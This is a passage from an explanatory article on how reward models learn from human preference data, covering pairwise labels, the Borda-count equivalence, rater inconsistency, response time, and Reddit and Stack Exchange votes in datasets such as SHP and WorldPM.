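loss = −ln P(chosen response over rejected response)

If the reward model gave the chosen response a 90% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total loss as small as possible.

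Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 60 choose A. If the developer trains on all 100 choices, the reward model's loss is smallest when A scores 0.41 higher than B, which correctly predicts a 60% preference. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the loss keeps shrinking however large the gap becomes. The same happens when a comparison has only one label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that large datasets typically include each comparison only once. The reward model then has to estimate from similar pairs whether a preference is closer to 60% or to 90%.

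### What a comparison fixes

Each pairwise label comes from one person who has seen both responses, which removes some of the problems with votes. One is leniency. Suppose a rater's opinion of each response is its quality plus a personal amount *g*, which is high for generous raters and low for harsh ones. The difference between the two opinions is

(quality of A + *g*) − (quality of B + *g*) = quality of A − quality of B

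A harsh rater who dislikes both responses and a generous rater who likes both can give the same label. Community Notes has to estimate each rater's leniency from past ratings, but leniency cancels out in a pairwise comparison.

A comparison also gives both responses the same exposure, whereas a Reddit comment at the top of a page can collect far more votes than an equally good one below it. Herding is also less likely if raters can't see each other's choices. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair independently.

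Comparisons can also reveal differences that separate ratings miss. In the same project, raters scored each of two responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale before choosing between them. When the two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

The order of the responses may still influence raters somewhat. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing each pair in random order would spread any effect of reading order evenly across the models and separate the two explanations.

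Despite these advantages, a comparison doesn't record any absolute judgment. A preference for the less dangerous of two bad medical answers looks the same as a preference for the clearer of two good ones. An upvote or a "helpful" rating at least shows approval. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by letting raters mark both responses as invalid, and then left those ratings out of the training data.

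### What one label leaves out

A 60% preference for A over B can describe different groups. In one group, all 100 people lean slightly towards A and would each choose it 60% of the time. In another, 60 people would always choose A and 40 would always choose B. Both groups produce about 60 labels for A. The Bradley–Terry model gives both the same score difference, 0.41, because it has only one number to represent both how strongly each person feels and how much people disagree.

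The basic label also leaves out the reason for the choice and, in many datasets, who made it, but developers can collect more detail. MultiPref, a public dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues use, has four judgments of each pair from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. It records whether each preference was clear or slight, which response was more helpful, truthful or harmless, and the rater's reasons.

Asking raters for reasons can add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters who marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair, 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. The increase was small partly because the prompts were difficult and the responses long, so most of the work was reading. With short answers, the extra questions would probably increase the time by a larger percentage.

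Collecting this information does not mean that it reaches the reward model. Wang and colleagues recorded strength on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They then processed the ratings of each pair as follows:

1. They kept the three most similar ratings.
2. They dropped the pair if those three ratings were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of tasks.
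3. They averaged the three ratings and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
4. They dropped the pair if the result was 0, which applied to 22% of samples.

Ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fail at step 2, because even the three closest span four points. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 fail at step 4, although two of the three people preferred the first response. These rules raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88.

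Dropping the disputed pairs was sensible if most of the disagreement came from careless reading. But dropping them raises measured agreement whatever caused the disagreement, so the improvement can't show that those pairs were errors. Contested items are especially likely to be dropped, and the reward model then has to score that kind of response by generalizing from less disputed examples.

### Two blocs under three systems

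The street debate can show how net scores, pairwise labels and bridging treat the same opinions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the council should do about traffic on the street, and 100 people judge three answers. A large bloc of 60 usually wants fewer cars, and a small bloc of 40 usually doesn't. One answer recommends closing the street permanently (Closure), another recommends trying a weekend closure (Trial), and the third recommends letting only residents drive in (Permits).

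| Answer | Approval in the large bloc | Approval in the small bloc | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Trial | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Permits | 20 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

All three answers have the same net score and approval rate. To turn these opinions into pairwise labels, we assume that a person who approves of one answer and disapproves of another prefers the first, and that everyone else is indifferent. We also assume that the 20 people in the large bloc who like Permits like Trial as well.

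| Contest | Large bloc | Small bloc | Result | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure against Trial | 24 prefer Closure | 24 prefer Trial | 24–24 | 52 |
| Closure against Permits | 40 prefer Closure | 40 prefer Permits | 40–40 | 20 |
| Trial against Permits | 16 prefer Trial | 16 prefer Permits | 16–16 | 68 |

Every contest is even, with or without the assumption about who likes both Trial and Permits. If *k* people approve of both answers in a pair, then 60 − *k* people approve of only the first and 60 − *k* of only the second. The result is a draw whether the developer leaves out ties or splits them equally. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels would give all three answers the same score.

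Knowing who belongs to each bloc separates the answers. The table shows two simple ways to combine the blocs' approval rates.

| Answer | Large bloc | Small bloc | Average of the two rates | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trial | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Permits | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The average puts Permits first, and the lower rate puts Trial first. Neither rule is neutral. The average gives each member of the small bloc one and a half times the weight of a member of the large bloc, so Permits wins even though two-thirds of the large bloc reject it. The lower rate favors answers that neither bloc strongly opposes, but it would let a bloc of five people veto an answer that everyone else liked.

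Both rules are simplifications of a real bridging algorithm. Community Notes has no record of who belongs to which bloc, so it infers viewpoints from past ratings. With the same simplified arithmetic as in the earlier examples, and the blocs again at 0.5 and −0.5, the note intercepts would be about 0.10 for Closure, 0.20 for Trial and 0.27 for Permits. Ranking by the average of the two rates gives the same order, but all three intercepts are below the 0.40 needed for display.

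Real comparisons could also contain information that approvals don't. Of the 52 people whose approvals show no preference between Closure and Trial, 36 belong to the large bloc and approve of both. If those 36 all liked Closure a little better and the other 16 split evenly, Closure would win 68–32. The two answers tie on votes, but the labels would then favour the one that the whole small bloc rejects.

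### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Training a reward model produces one score per response, even when raters differ in ways the model's input doesn't record. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score represents. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income, mood or understanding of the instructions.

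Their main result is that the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule usually applied to ranked ballots. On a ballot, a candidate gets one point for each rival ranked below them. For pairwise labels, the Borda count of a response is its average share of wins against all the responses, counting a contest with itself as half a win:

Borda count of A = (sum of A's shares of wins) / (number of responses)

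Training minimizes the total loss by matching each response's total predicted wins to its total actual wins. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same set of opponents, so it must also have more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

A Borda count can rank responses in a different order than their average benefit to people would. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, restated here for ten people. Each number is how much one person would benefit from one response.

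| Response | Six people | Three people | One person | Average benefit | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | −1.03 |

A beats both B and C by 6–4, and B beats C by 9–1. The Borda count of A is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, and that of B is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The reward model therefore scores B higher, although A has more than twice the average benefit and most people prefer A to B. It would predict that 54% of people choose B over A, but 40% do.

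B benefits from its large win over C. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B. So the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer compares them with.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a simpler case with only two kinds of answer. A chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. That slightly improves the answers for most users, but students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college.

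Comparisons alone can't always show which response is better on average, whatever formula is used. Suppose everyone gets a benefit of 0 from response A. If half of them gain 3 from response B and the other half lose 1, B is better on average. If half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, B is worse on average. In both cases, the labels split 50–50, so no amount of such data could tell the two cases apart.

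The result does not mean that reward models usually get the order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count and average benefit agree when people's opinions vary independently and in the same way for every response. A wrong order is more likely when some responses are contested and others are not. Many prompts have only two labelled responses, so the order also depends on how the reward model generalises between prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

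Average benefit isn't obviously the right target either. Using it means assuming that one person's 10 is comparable with another's 3, and that a large gain for some people can outweigh small losses for many others. In Lambert and colleagues' account, the idea that all preferences can be quantified goes back through early utility theory, and social scientists have rarely settled the debates about how to measure preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

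Raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences under a Borda count. In the ten-person example, the six people who like A could falsely choose C over B. B would then lose to C 3–7, and its Borda count would fall to 0.40. C would rise to 0.53, leaving A in first place. Paid crowdworkers may have little reason to do this, but organised users who rate a chatbot's answers might.

### Whether a rater would choose the same way again

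Repeating a comparison with the same person can help separate disagreement from error. In the earlier student-loan example, a 70% share for answer A had three possible explanations. If a rater misreads with probability *e*, and misreads independently each time, two labels from that person will differ with probability

2*e*(1 − *e*)

The three explanations predict very different results for a second round of labels.

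| Would prefer A if they read correctly | Misreading rate | First labels for A | Raters whose second label differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 18% |
| 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

A developer could therefore estimate the error rate from the repeats and then work out how many people really prefer each answer. The method fails if people make the same mistake twice or change their minds between rounds.

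*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants chose between pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on information about the participant. Three days later, ten of the participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

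This difference is in the direction we would expect if strong preferences are more stable, but the sample is too small to settle the question. The 95% Wilson ranges are 60–84% for strong preferences and 41–74% for slight ones, and they overlap even before accounting for all the answers coming from only ten people. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so some of the inconsistent raters may have softened their view instead of reversing it. The researchers still decided to test their reward models only on the stronger preferences.

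In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons and showed the same six scenarios twice, with the patients and their details in a new order. On average, people departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

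The two studies measured consistency differently, which may exaggerate how much steadier these people were than the ten in the three-day test. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives the same answer on two random occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). For someone who departs 6% of the time, the figure is 89%. The hardest kidney choices may therefore have been about as unstable as the choices between chatbot answers. Keswani and colleagues also excluded people who failed attention checks, so answers might change more often in data collected less selectively.

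Some of those changes may have been improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer would have good reason to prefer the later label if the person changed their answer after more thought, but the earlier label would be better if the person was just tired in the second session. The two labels alone don't show which happened.

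Inconsistent answers can also shift the overall result instead of averaging out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed datasets in which people scored responses instead of choosing between them. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Part of that variation may come from how people use a scale, a problem that comparisons avoid. In a dataset about harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

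Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets mostly lack the repeated items that such checks need. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters. They usually don't record how long raters had been working, when they took breaks or what they had just read.

Those details matter if they affect many raters in the same way. For example, people who have spent hours reading distressing material might become more likely to choose warm, reassuring answers. This would have little effect on the data if only a few raters were in that state at any time, but if the whole workforce were, hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis to test and don't claim that it has affected any particular model. They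 acknowledge that most public evidence of strain concerns content moderation, with much less about people who compare chatbot answers.

A label's date can also matter because the consequences of advice may appear later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments made during a conversation can mislead in such cases. Someone may prefer advice to invest her spare money, then regret it six months later when she needs the money. Asking her again after three days would probably not reveal this, so her label could be stable and still be a poor guide to what helped her.

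### Response time as evidence of strength

A developer could also learn something about how strong a preference is from how long the rater took to choose. People often choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem nearly equal. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of someone who strongly wants to skip a product and does so at once.

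Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological theory called the drift-diffusion model to connect time with preference. The model describes a choice in three steps:

1. A person starts without leaning towards either option.
2. Evidence builds up with random noise, and on average moves towards the option they like better. The stronger the preference, *v*, the faster it moves.
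3. The person chooses when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, *a*. A more cautious person has a higher threshold.

The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 2*av*. The average decision time is

*a* × tanh(*av*) / *v*

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* increases. If *v* is 0, the average time is *a*². With a threshold of 1, the formulas give these values:

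| Chance that the person chooses A | Score difference | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.43 |

Response time hardly distinguishes a weak preference from indifference. It is more useful for strong preferences, where choices are so predictable that they give little information about the preference's strength.

Response time can also help distinguish the two groups that both split 60–40. If all 100 people lean slightly towards A, they take 0.99 units of time on average to choose. If 60 people choose A 99% of the time and 40 choose B 99% of the time, the labels still split about 60–40, but the average time is only 0.43. Fast choices in both directions suggest strong disagreement, even in anonymous data.

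Echenique, Fallah and colleagues use this idea to estimate average preference from anonymous choices in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026). They give each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, then average the weighted choices. If the drift-diffusion model is correct and everyone has the same threshold, the estimate approaches the true average as the data grow, even when each person makes only one choice. The method avoids the limit that Siththaranjan and colleagues found because response times add information that the labels lack.

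They tested the method on data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, its estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the average of the individual preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. The usual method, which uses choices alone, was already close at 0.993 to 0.994, so the practical gain was small.

Hesitation is harder to measure when raters choose between chatbot answers, because they may spend most of the time reading. When a rater spends 419 seconds on a pair, differences in reading speed and text length can easily hide a few seconds of hesitation. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on choices between images and acknowledge that reading time may vary with the text. Raters also differ in caution, so a slow choice may come from a careful person with a strong preference.

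Evidence from real text preferences is discouraging so far. Kaufmann and colleagues used response times in MultiPref to rank comparisons by preference strength, but the times were not a useful signal, even when compared only within each rater. Raters also had to report strength and write reasons, which probably obscured the time they needed to choose, so a simpler task might give better results.

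Agreement among the four raters was a better signal in that dataset. Using it to rank comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy on a separate test by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement differs from strength of preference. If two raters strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, treating their low agreement as a weak preference confuses a contested item with one that nobody cares about. Combining agreement with each rater's stated strength would separate those cases, at least when raters use "clear" and "slight" in similar ways.

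### What each system records, releases and uses

The table compares Reddit votes and Community Notes ratings with two kinds of pairwise data. HelpSteer2-Preference has its own row because it includes much more than a typical set of labels.

| System | Records | Releases | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | Each user's vote on an item, with no reason or strength | Score and upvote percentage for posts, score alone for comments | Net score and age to rank "hot" posts; upvote and downvote totals to rank "Best" comments |
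| Community Notes ratings | Each contributor's rating of each note, its time, and optional tags for reasons | Ratings under pseudonyms, status histories and scoring code, but not deleted notes | Ratings, and the leniency and viewpoint factors estimated from them, to decide which notes to show |
| Typical pairwise labels | The prompt, both responses and the choice; sometimes the time and the rater's identity | In public datasets, the prompt, responses and choice, often timestamps, and sometimes rater identities | Usually only the choice, in the Bradley–Terry loss |
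| HelpSteer2-Preference | Direction, strength and written reasons from three to five people per pair | Preference direction, strength and written reasons | Direction, and in some versions strength or reasons, after removing many of the pairs on which raters disagreed |

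## Forum votes as training data

Paying people to compare responses is slow and expensive, while forums already hold millions of questions that each have several scored answers. A developer can create a pairwise label at almost no cost by taking two answers to the same question and recording the higher-scoring one as preferred.

A preference label derived from forum votes looks just like one from a crowdworker, and the Bradley–Terry loss treats them the same way, but nobody may have compared the two answers. One group of readers voted on the first, and another group, possibly a hundred times larger, voted on the second. Leniency cancels out and exposure is equal when one rater judges both answers, but not when separate groups vote on them.

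### How Stanford turned scores into preferences

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which researchers at Stanford released in 2023, contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Its creators intended each label to show which comment was more helpful. They built the dataset roughly as follows:

1. They took the 1,000 top-scoring posts in each subreddit and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit.
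2. They kept unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10.
3. They collected up to 50 comments per post and kept direct replies with a score of at least 2. They left out comments by moderators, deleted users and the post's own author.
4. They looked at every possible pair of comments under a post. If the later comment had the higher score, they recorded it as preferred. If the earlier one did, they dropped the pair.

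The last step corrects for exposure. An older comment may have a higher score only because it had more time to collect votes. When a newer comment has the higher score, extra time can't explain its lead, so the creators infer that readers liked it more.

The dataset's card (its documentation) contradicts itself about which comment came first. The introduction gives the rule as above, but the list of selection criteria says that the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other. The definition of the "seconds_difference" field supports the introduction. The field counts the seconds from when the less preferred comment was created to when the more preferred one was, and according to the card it is never negative. The preferred comment is therefore the later one or, rarely, one from the same second. Anyone who followed the selection list literally would keep the pairs that the creators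 wanted to avoid.

### What the timing rule keeps and loses

Suppose a post gets three comments, in this order, with final scores of 40, 10 and 25. The dataset keeps the pair with the second and third comments, because the third scored higher and came later. The first comment outscores the other two but is the oldest, so the dataset drops both pairs that include it, and the highest-scoring comment never appears.

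The first comment under a post can only be the rejected one in a pair, and the last can only be the preferred one. A reward model might therefore learn signs that a comment came late, such as a reference to what other people have already suggested. The creators shuffled the order of comments in each record, but that doesn't remove clues in the text. A late comment may also be better because its writer read the earlier ones. The label is then right, but the advantage has little to do with how well the writer would have answered alone.

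The rule also corrects for only one cause of unequal exposure. If the later comment is at the top of the page when a post starts to spread, it will get most of the new readers despite its shorter time on the site. SHP has timestamps for comments but not for votes, so nobody can use it to check how one comment overtook another.

The size of the time gap matters too. A comment posted six hours after its rival had a real disadvantage to overcome. If the gap was only ten seconds, the two comments started almost level, and an early vote or two could have decided which one rose. SHP treats both cases alike, although a developer could use the "seconds_difference" field to drop pairs with short gaps.

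The minimum score removes a different kind of information. Reddit adds 1 to each comment's score, so

score = 1 + upvotes − downvotes

A comment that nobody voted on has a score of 1, and so does a comment with 500 upvotes and 500 downvotes. SHP excludes both because its minimum score is 2, though the second would qualify with one fewer downvote. The minimum is a sensible defence against spam and abuse, but it means that even the rejected comments in SHP have more upvotes than downvotes. A reward model's training data from SHP therefore contains no examples of comments that most voters downvoted or that split voters exactly in half.

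### A disputed comment with a strong label

Other contested comments remain in the dataset, and some appear to be strongly endorsed. Suppose someone posts that cities should close residential streets to cars. One person replies early, explaining how ambulances would get through, and another replies later that drivers have had their way for long enough.

| Reply | Upvotes | Downvotes | Reddit score | Approval rate | Wilson lower bound |
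|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 14 | 0 | 15 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Later | 520 | 490 | 31 | 51% | 0.49 |

The later reply has the higher score, so SHP would record it as preferred. Its score is higher because 1,010 people voted on it and only 14 voted on the other. Reddit's "Best" sort, which uses the Wilson bound, would rank the earlier reply first.

Stanford's dataset card recommends training mainly on strong preferences, which it identifies by dividing the higher score by the lower. Here the ratio is 31/15, or about 2.07, so the pair passes a filter that keeps ratios of 2 or more. Such a filter reduces random error when two comments have similar audiences. But it passes a pair with scores of 4 and 2, which differ by only two votes, and rejects one with scores of 190 and 100. It also can't detect disagreement, because the dataset includes the upvote percentage of each post but not of each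 comment.

Disputes like this are most likely in r/changemyview, a debate forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. It supplies 41,646 of the pairs, or 10.8%, more than any other subreddit except those for engineering, cooking and baking questions. The creators looked for subreddits where people valued replies for their helpfulness and where the subject had some objective basis. Baking questions fit that description well, but in a debate, a vote may reward a good argument or just a welcome conclusion. The example shows what the rule allows, but the dataset doesn't show how many of the 41,646 pairs involve a contested comment.

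### The creators' caveats and their defence

The creators list several limitations in the card. The preferred comment isn't necessarily the more accurate one, and Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The creators also warn that people can see a comment's score before they vote, which Muchnik's experiment showed can raise its later ratings. The labels may therefore differ from what independent voters would have chosen, and models trained on them may not suit settings where people judge responses without seeing a score.

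rayhou (2023), in *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, asked whether the creators had also allowed for the way Reddit sorts comments. The Stanford team replied that position and herding were why they had filtered by creation time. A later comment that ends up ahead must have overcome these biases at some point, even if it benefited from them afterwards. They accepted that scores are a biased estimate of how much people like a comment, and that early voters count for more than late ones, but they maintained that the direction of the preference is valid.

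This is a reasonable defence when the earlier comment already had a good score and a high position. It is less convincing when the two comments appeared close together, because the earlier one had hardly any lead. It also doesn't account for disagreement, since a comment can overtake another on net score by attracting far more voters, as the reply about drivers did, without a larger share of readers approving of it.

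The team added that sorting isn't much of an issue in practice, because SHP has about the same balance of labels as HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices from the AI company Anthropic, and because models trained and tested on each dataset reach similar accuracy. But SHP's creators produced that balance by shuffling the comments, so it isn't evidence about bias. The similar accuracy shows that a model can learn to predict the labels, but the labels could still be wrong.

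### Why accurate predictions do not validate the labels

The same team trained SteamSHP-XL, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The two datasets had 20,753 test pairs, of which 18,621 were short enough for the model. According to the documentation for Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL*, it picked the preferred response in 72.8% of those 18,621 pairs. The team limited the SHP training data to pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and used no more than five pairs per post.

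Accuracy ranged from 67.4% for baking to 80.7% for legal advice. It was 70.4% for r/changemyview, so votes on debates were somewhat harder to predict than votes on most subjects. Votes on baking were even harder to predict, so controversy isn't the only source of difficulty.

The test labels come from the same rule as the training labels, so they share its biases. Suppose that in 80 of 100 test pairs the label favours the more helpful comment, and in the other 20 voters preferred a joke to a helpful reply. A model that always chose the more helpful comment would score 80%. A model that had also learned when voters reward jokes could score 100%, even though it would be worse at choosing the more helpful comment, which is what the labels were supposed to teach. Random label errors would lower both models' test accuracy, but a bias that a model can recognise from the text raises its test accuracy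 if it copies that bias.

The Stanford team also reported that the filtered SHP data contain more "usable information" about the label than HH-RLHF does. Usable information measures how much a model can learn about the label from the text, so the same objection applies. The crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF may be harder to predict partly because each reflects one person's tastes, whereas a Reddit score combines many people's votes.

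A better check compares the model's scores with evidence from outside the votes. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) did this with a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes. The model scored AI-written answers based on relevant evidence lower than irrelevant answers that people wrote to related questions. A model can rarely learn from that site's votes to penalise an answer to the wrong question, because people who post there are nearly always trying to answer the right one. A test using more votes would probably have missed the fault for the same reason.

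### Anthropic's pretraining on votes

Forum votes were used in reward modelling before SHP. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes work at Anthropic in which researchers took an ordinary language model, trained it on millions of pairs from public websites, and then trained it further on a much smaller set of human judgments. They called the middle stage, which used the forum votes, "preference model pretraining". A preference model is the same thing as a reward model.

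For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer with *v* votes the value

log₂(1 + *v*), rounded to the nearest whole number

and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes got −1, which suggests that *v* was a net score even though the paper calls it upvotes. They then paired answers that had different values. Answers with 7 and 8 votes both get 3, so they can't form a pair, while an accepted answer with 7 votes ties with an unaccepted one with 15. The formula therefore ignores most small differences. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

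Reddit supplied another 1.1 million pairs, from a list of subreddits that included r/changemyview. The comment with more upvotes counted as the better one. The paper describes no correction for posting time, so an earlier comment could rank higher just because it had more time to collect votes. A third source, with 1.4 million pairs, used Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

The extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn from few human judgments, and it helped more with 500 pairs of judgments than with 5,000. But the votes themselves seem to have been a poor guide. In tests with Reddit data, models that learned only to predict the votes eventually did worse than models that had skipped the stage. The stage helped when models also learned to imitate the better text in each pair. Askell and colleagues suspect that models trained only to predict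 votes learn trivial features, such as length.

They also got better results by training the model to label the winning text in each pair "good" and the losing text "bad", instead of teaching it a full ranking. This raised later accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs of human judgments and 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a detailed ranking learned from votes may conflict with what people want in the final task, so the model has to unlearn it.

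Training on votes first is safer than using them as the final standard, because later judgments can correct what the model learned. This correction is probably weakest on subjects that the smaller dataset of later judgments hardly covers. The tests measured average accuracy on summaries, common sense and ethics questions, so they don't show whether any bias on contested subjects remained.

### Larger datasets and current use

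Stanford NLP expanded its own collection in July 2023 with *SHP-2*, which contains 4.8 million preferences from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, according to its documentation. The new dataset keeps the timing rule but also includes Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, on the grounds that such answers are more likely to be wrong than abusive. It therefore has examples of disliked answers, which the first version excluded.

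Researchers were still training on the original SHP in 2026, and their papers often described its labels loosely. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) states the timing rule correctly. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) mentions only that the higher-rated comment counts as preferred. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the data crowd-sourced quality judgements, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) says that Reddit users annotated one response as more helpful. Reddit users actually voted on separate comments, for whatever reasons they had, and Stanford researchers inferred the comparison afterwards.

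These papers mostly use SHP to test training methods, so errors in the labels won't necessarily affect a public chatbot, but the errors can still make the papers' results misleading. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, for example, measures accuracy on the same pairs it uses for training, so a model that copied the biases of the votes would score well.

Reddit votes also supply training data for creative writing. *LitBench* (2025) built a dataset of preferences between stories from Reddit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses 12,000 examples from this dataset and lists upvote counts as the source of the labels. *EnGRICH* (2026) also includes LitBench examples in its training mixture. Popularity is arguably a more natural standard for a story than for medical advice, but exposure can distort it just as much.

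The largest of these projects is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models. The team trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. They chose two answers with different net scores at random, counted the questioner's acceptance as an extra upvote, and described no timing rule.

They had first compared forums by training the same model on 800,000 pairs from each. The model trained on Reddit correctly predicted 55.1% of chatbot users' choices in a test, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 62.8% for Stack Exchange. Guessing would give 50%. Reddit's result might have been better with Stanford's timing rule or a different choice of subreddits. Even so, it suggests that Reddit votes are a poor substitute for direct comparisons.

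Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested whether pairs with a larger score gap make better training data. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks, starting with the test of chatbot users' choices.

| Gap in net score | Chatbot users' choices | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| 3–5 | 62.6% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 62.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

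Larger vote gaps helped on RewardBench, slightly hurt on RM-Bench and made almost no difference to the first test. The Stanford team found that larger gaps helped, but they measured gaps as ratios, used Reddit data and tested their model on other SHP labels. A large gap may make a vote-based label easier to predict without making it a better guide to what people prefer elsewhere.

With more training on the votes, the models got better at spotting factual errors and irrelevant answers, and the larger ones improved at judging mathematics and code. They showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference. The team used the 72-billion-parameter version as the starting point for a reward model in its internal RLHF process. The resulting chatbot did better on all five in-house tests than one whose reward model was built without it, with gains from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on code.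 Forum votes can therefore improve a company's reward model even when the company already has its own preference data.

The team at first assumed that the votes contained a lot of noise and tried to remove it with an existing reward model. That model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers set aside the pairs where it disagreed with the voters. When they trained new models on only those pairs, using the forum's labels, accuracy on RewardBench fell to between 16% and 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means the new models usually preferred the answer that the benchmark labels as worse.

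Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded that filtering mostly makes the data match the old reward model, and that developers should treat the apparent contradictions as genuine human preferences. They are right about the first point, but the experiment doesn't establish the second. Suppose that a tenth of the labels were wrong by accident. A good reward model would disagree with most of those labels, so the pairs set aside would have a high proportion of errors, and a model trained on them would also learn the reverse of what it should. The same result could come from voters with different values, from answers that won because of an early start, or from chance. Developers can't distinguish these cases using labels that record only which answer had the higher net score.

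## What reward models learn from contested judgments

A label made from two forum scores can't show whether readers disagreed. Some datasets, however, keep several people's judgments of the same pair of responses, so researchers can check whether a reward model treats pairs differently when raters disagreed about them.

### How reward models score split judgments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Diverging Preferences* on two datasets from earlier sections, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). They included the heavily disputed pairs that HelpSteer2's original public version had left out. They called a pair "diverging" if its raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

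They then read samples of these pairs to work out why people disagreed. The table shows how often they found each cause, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
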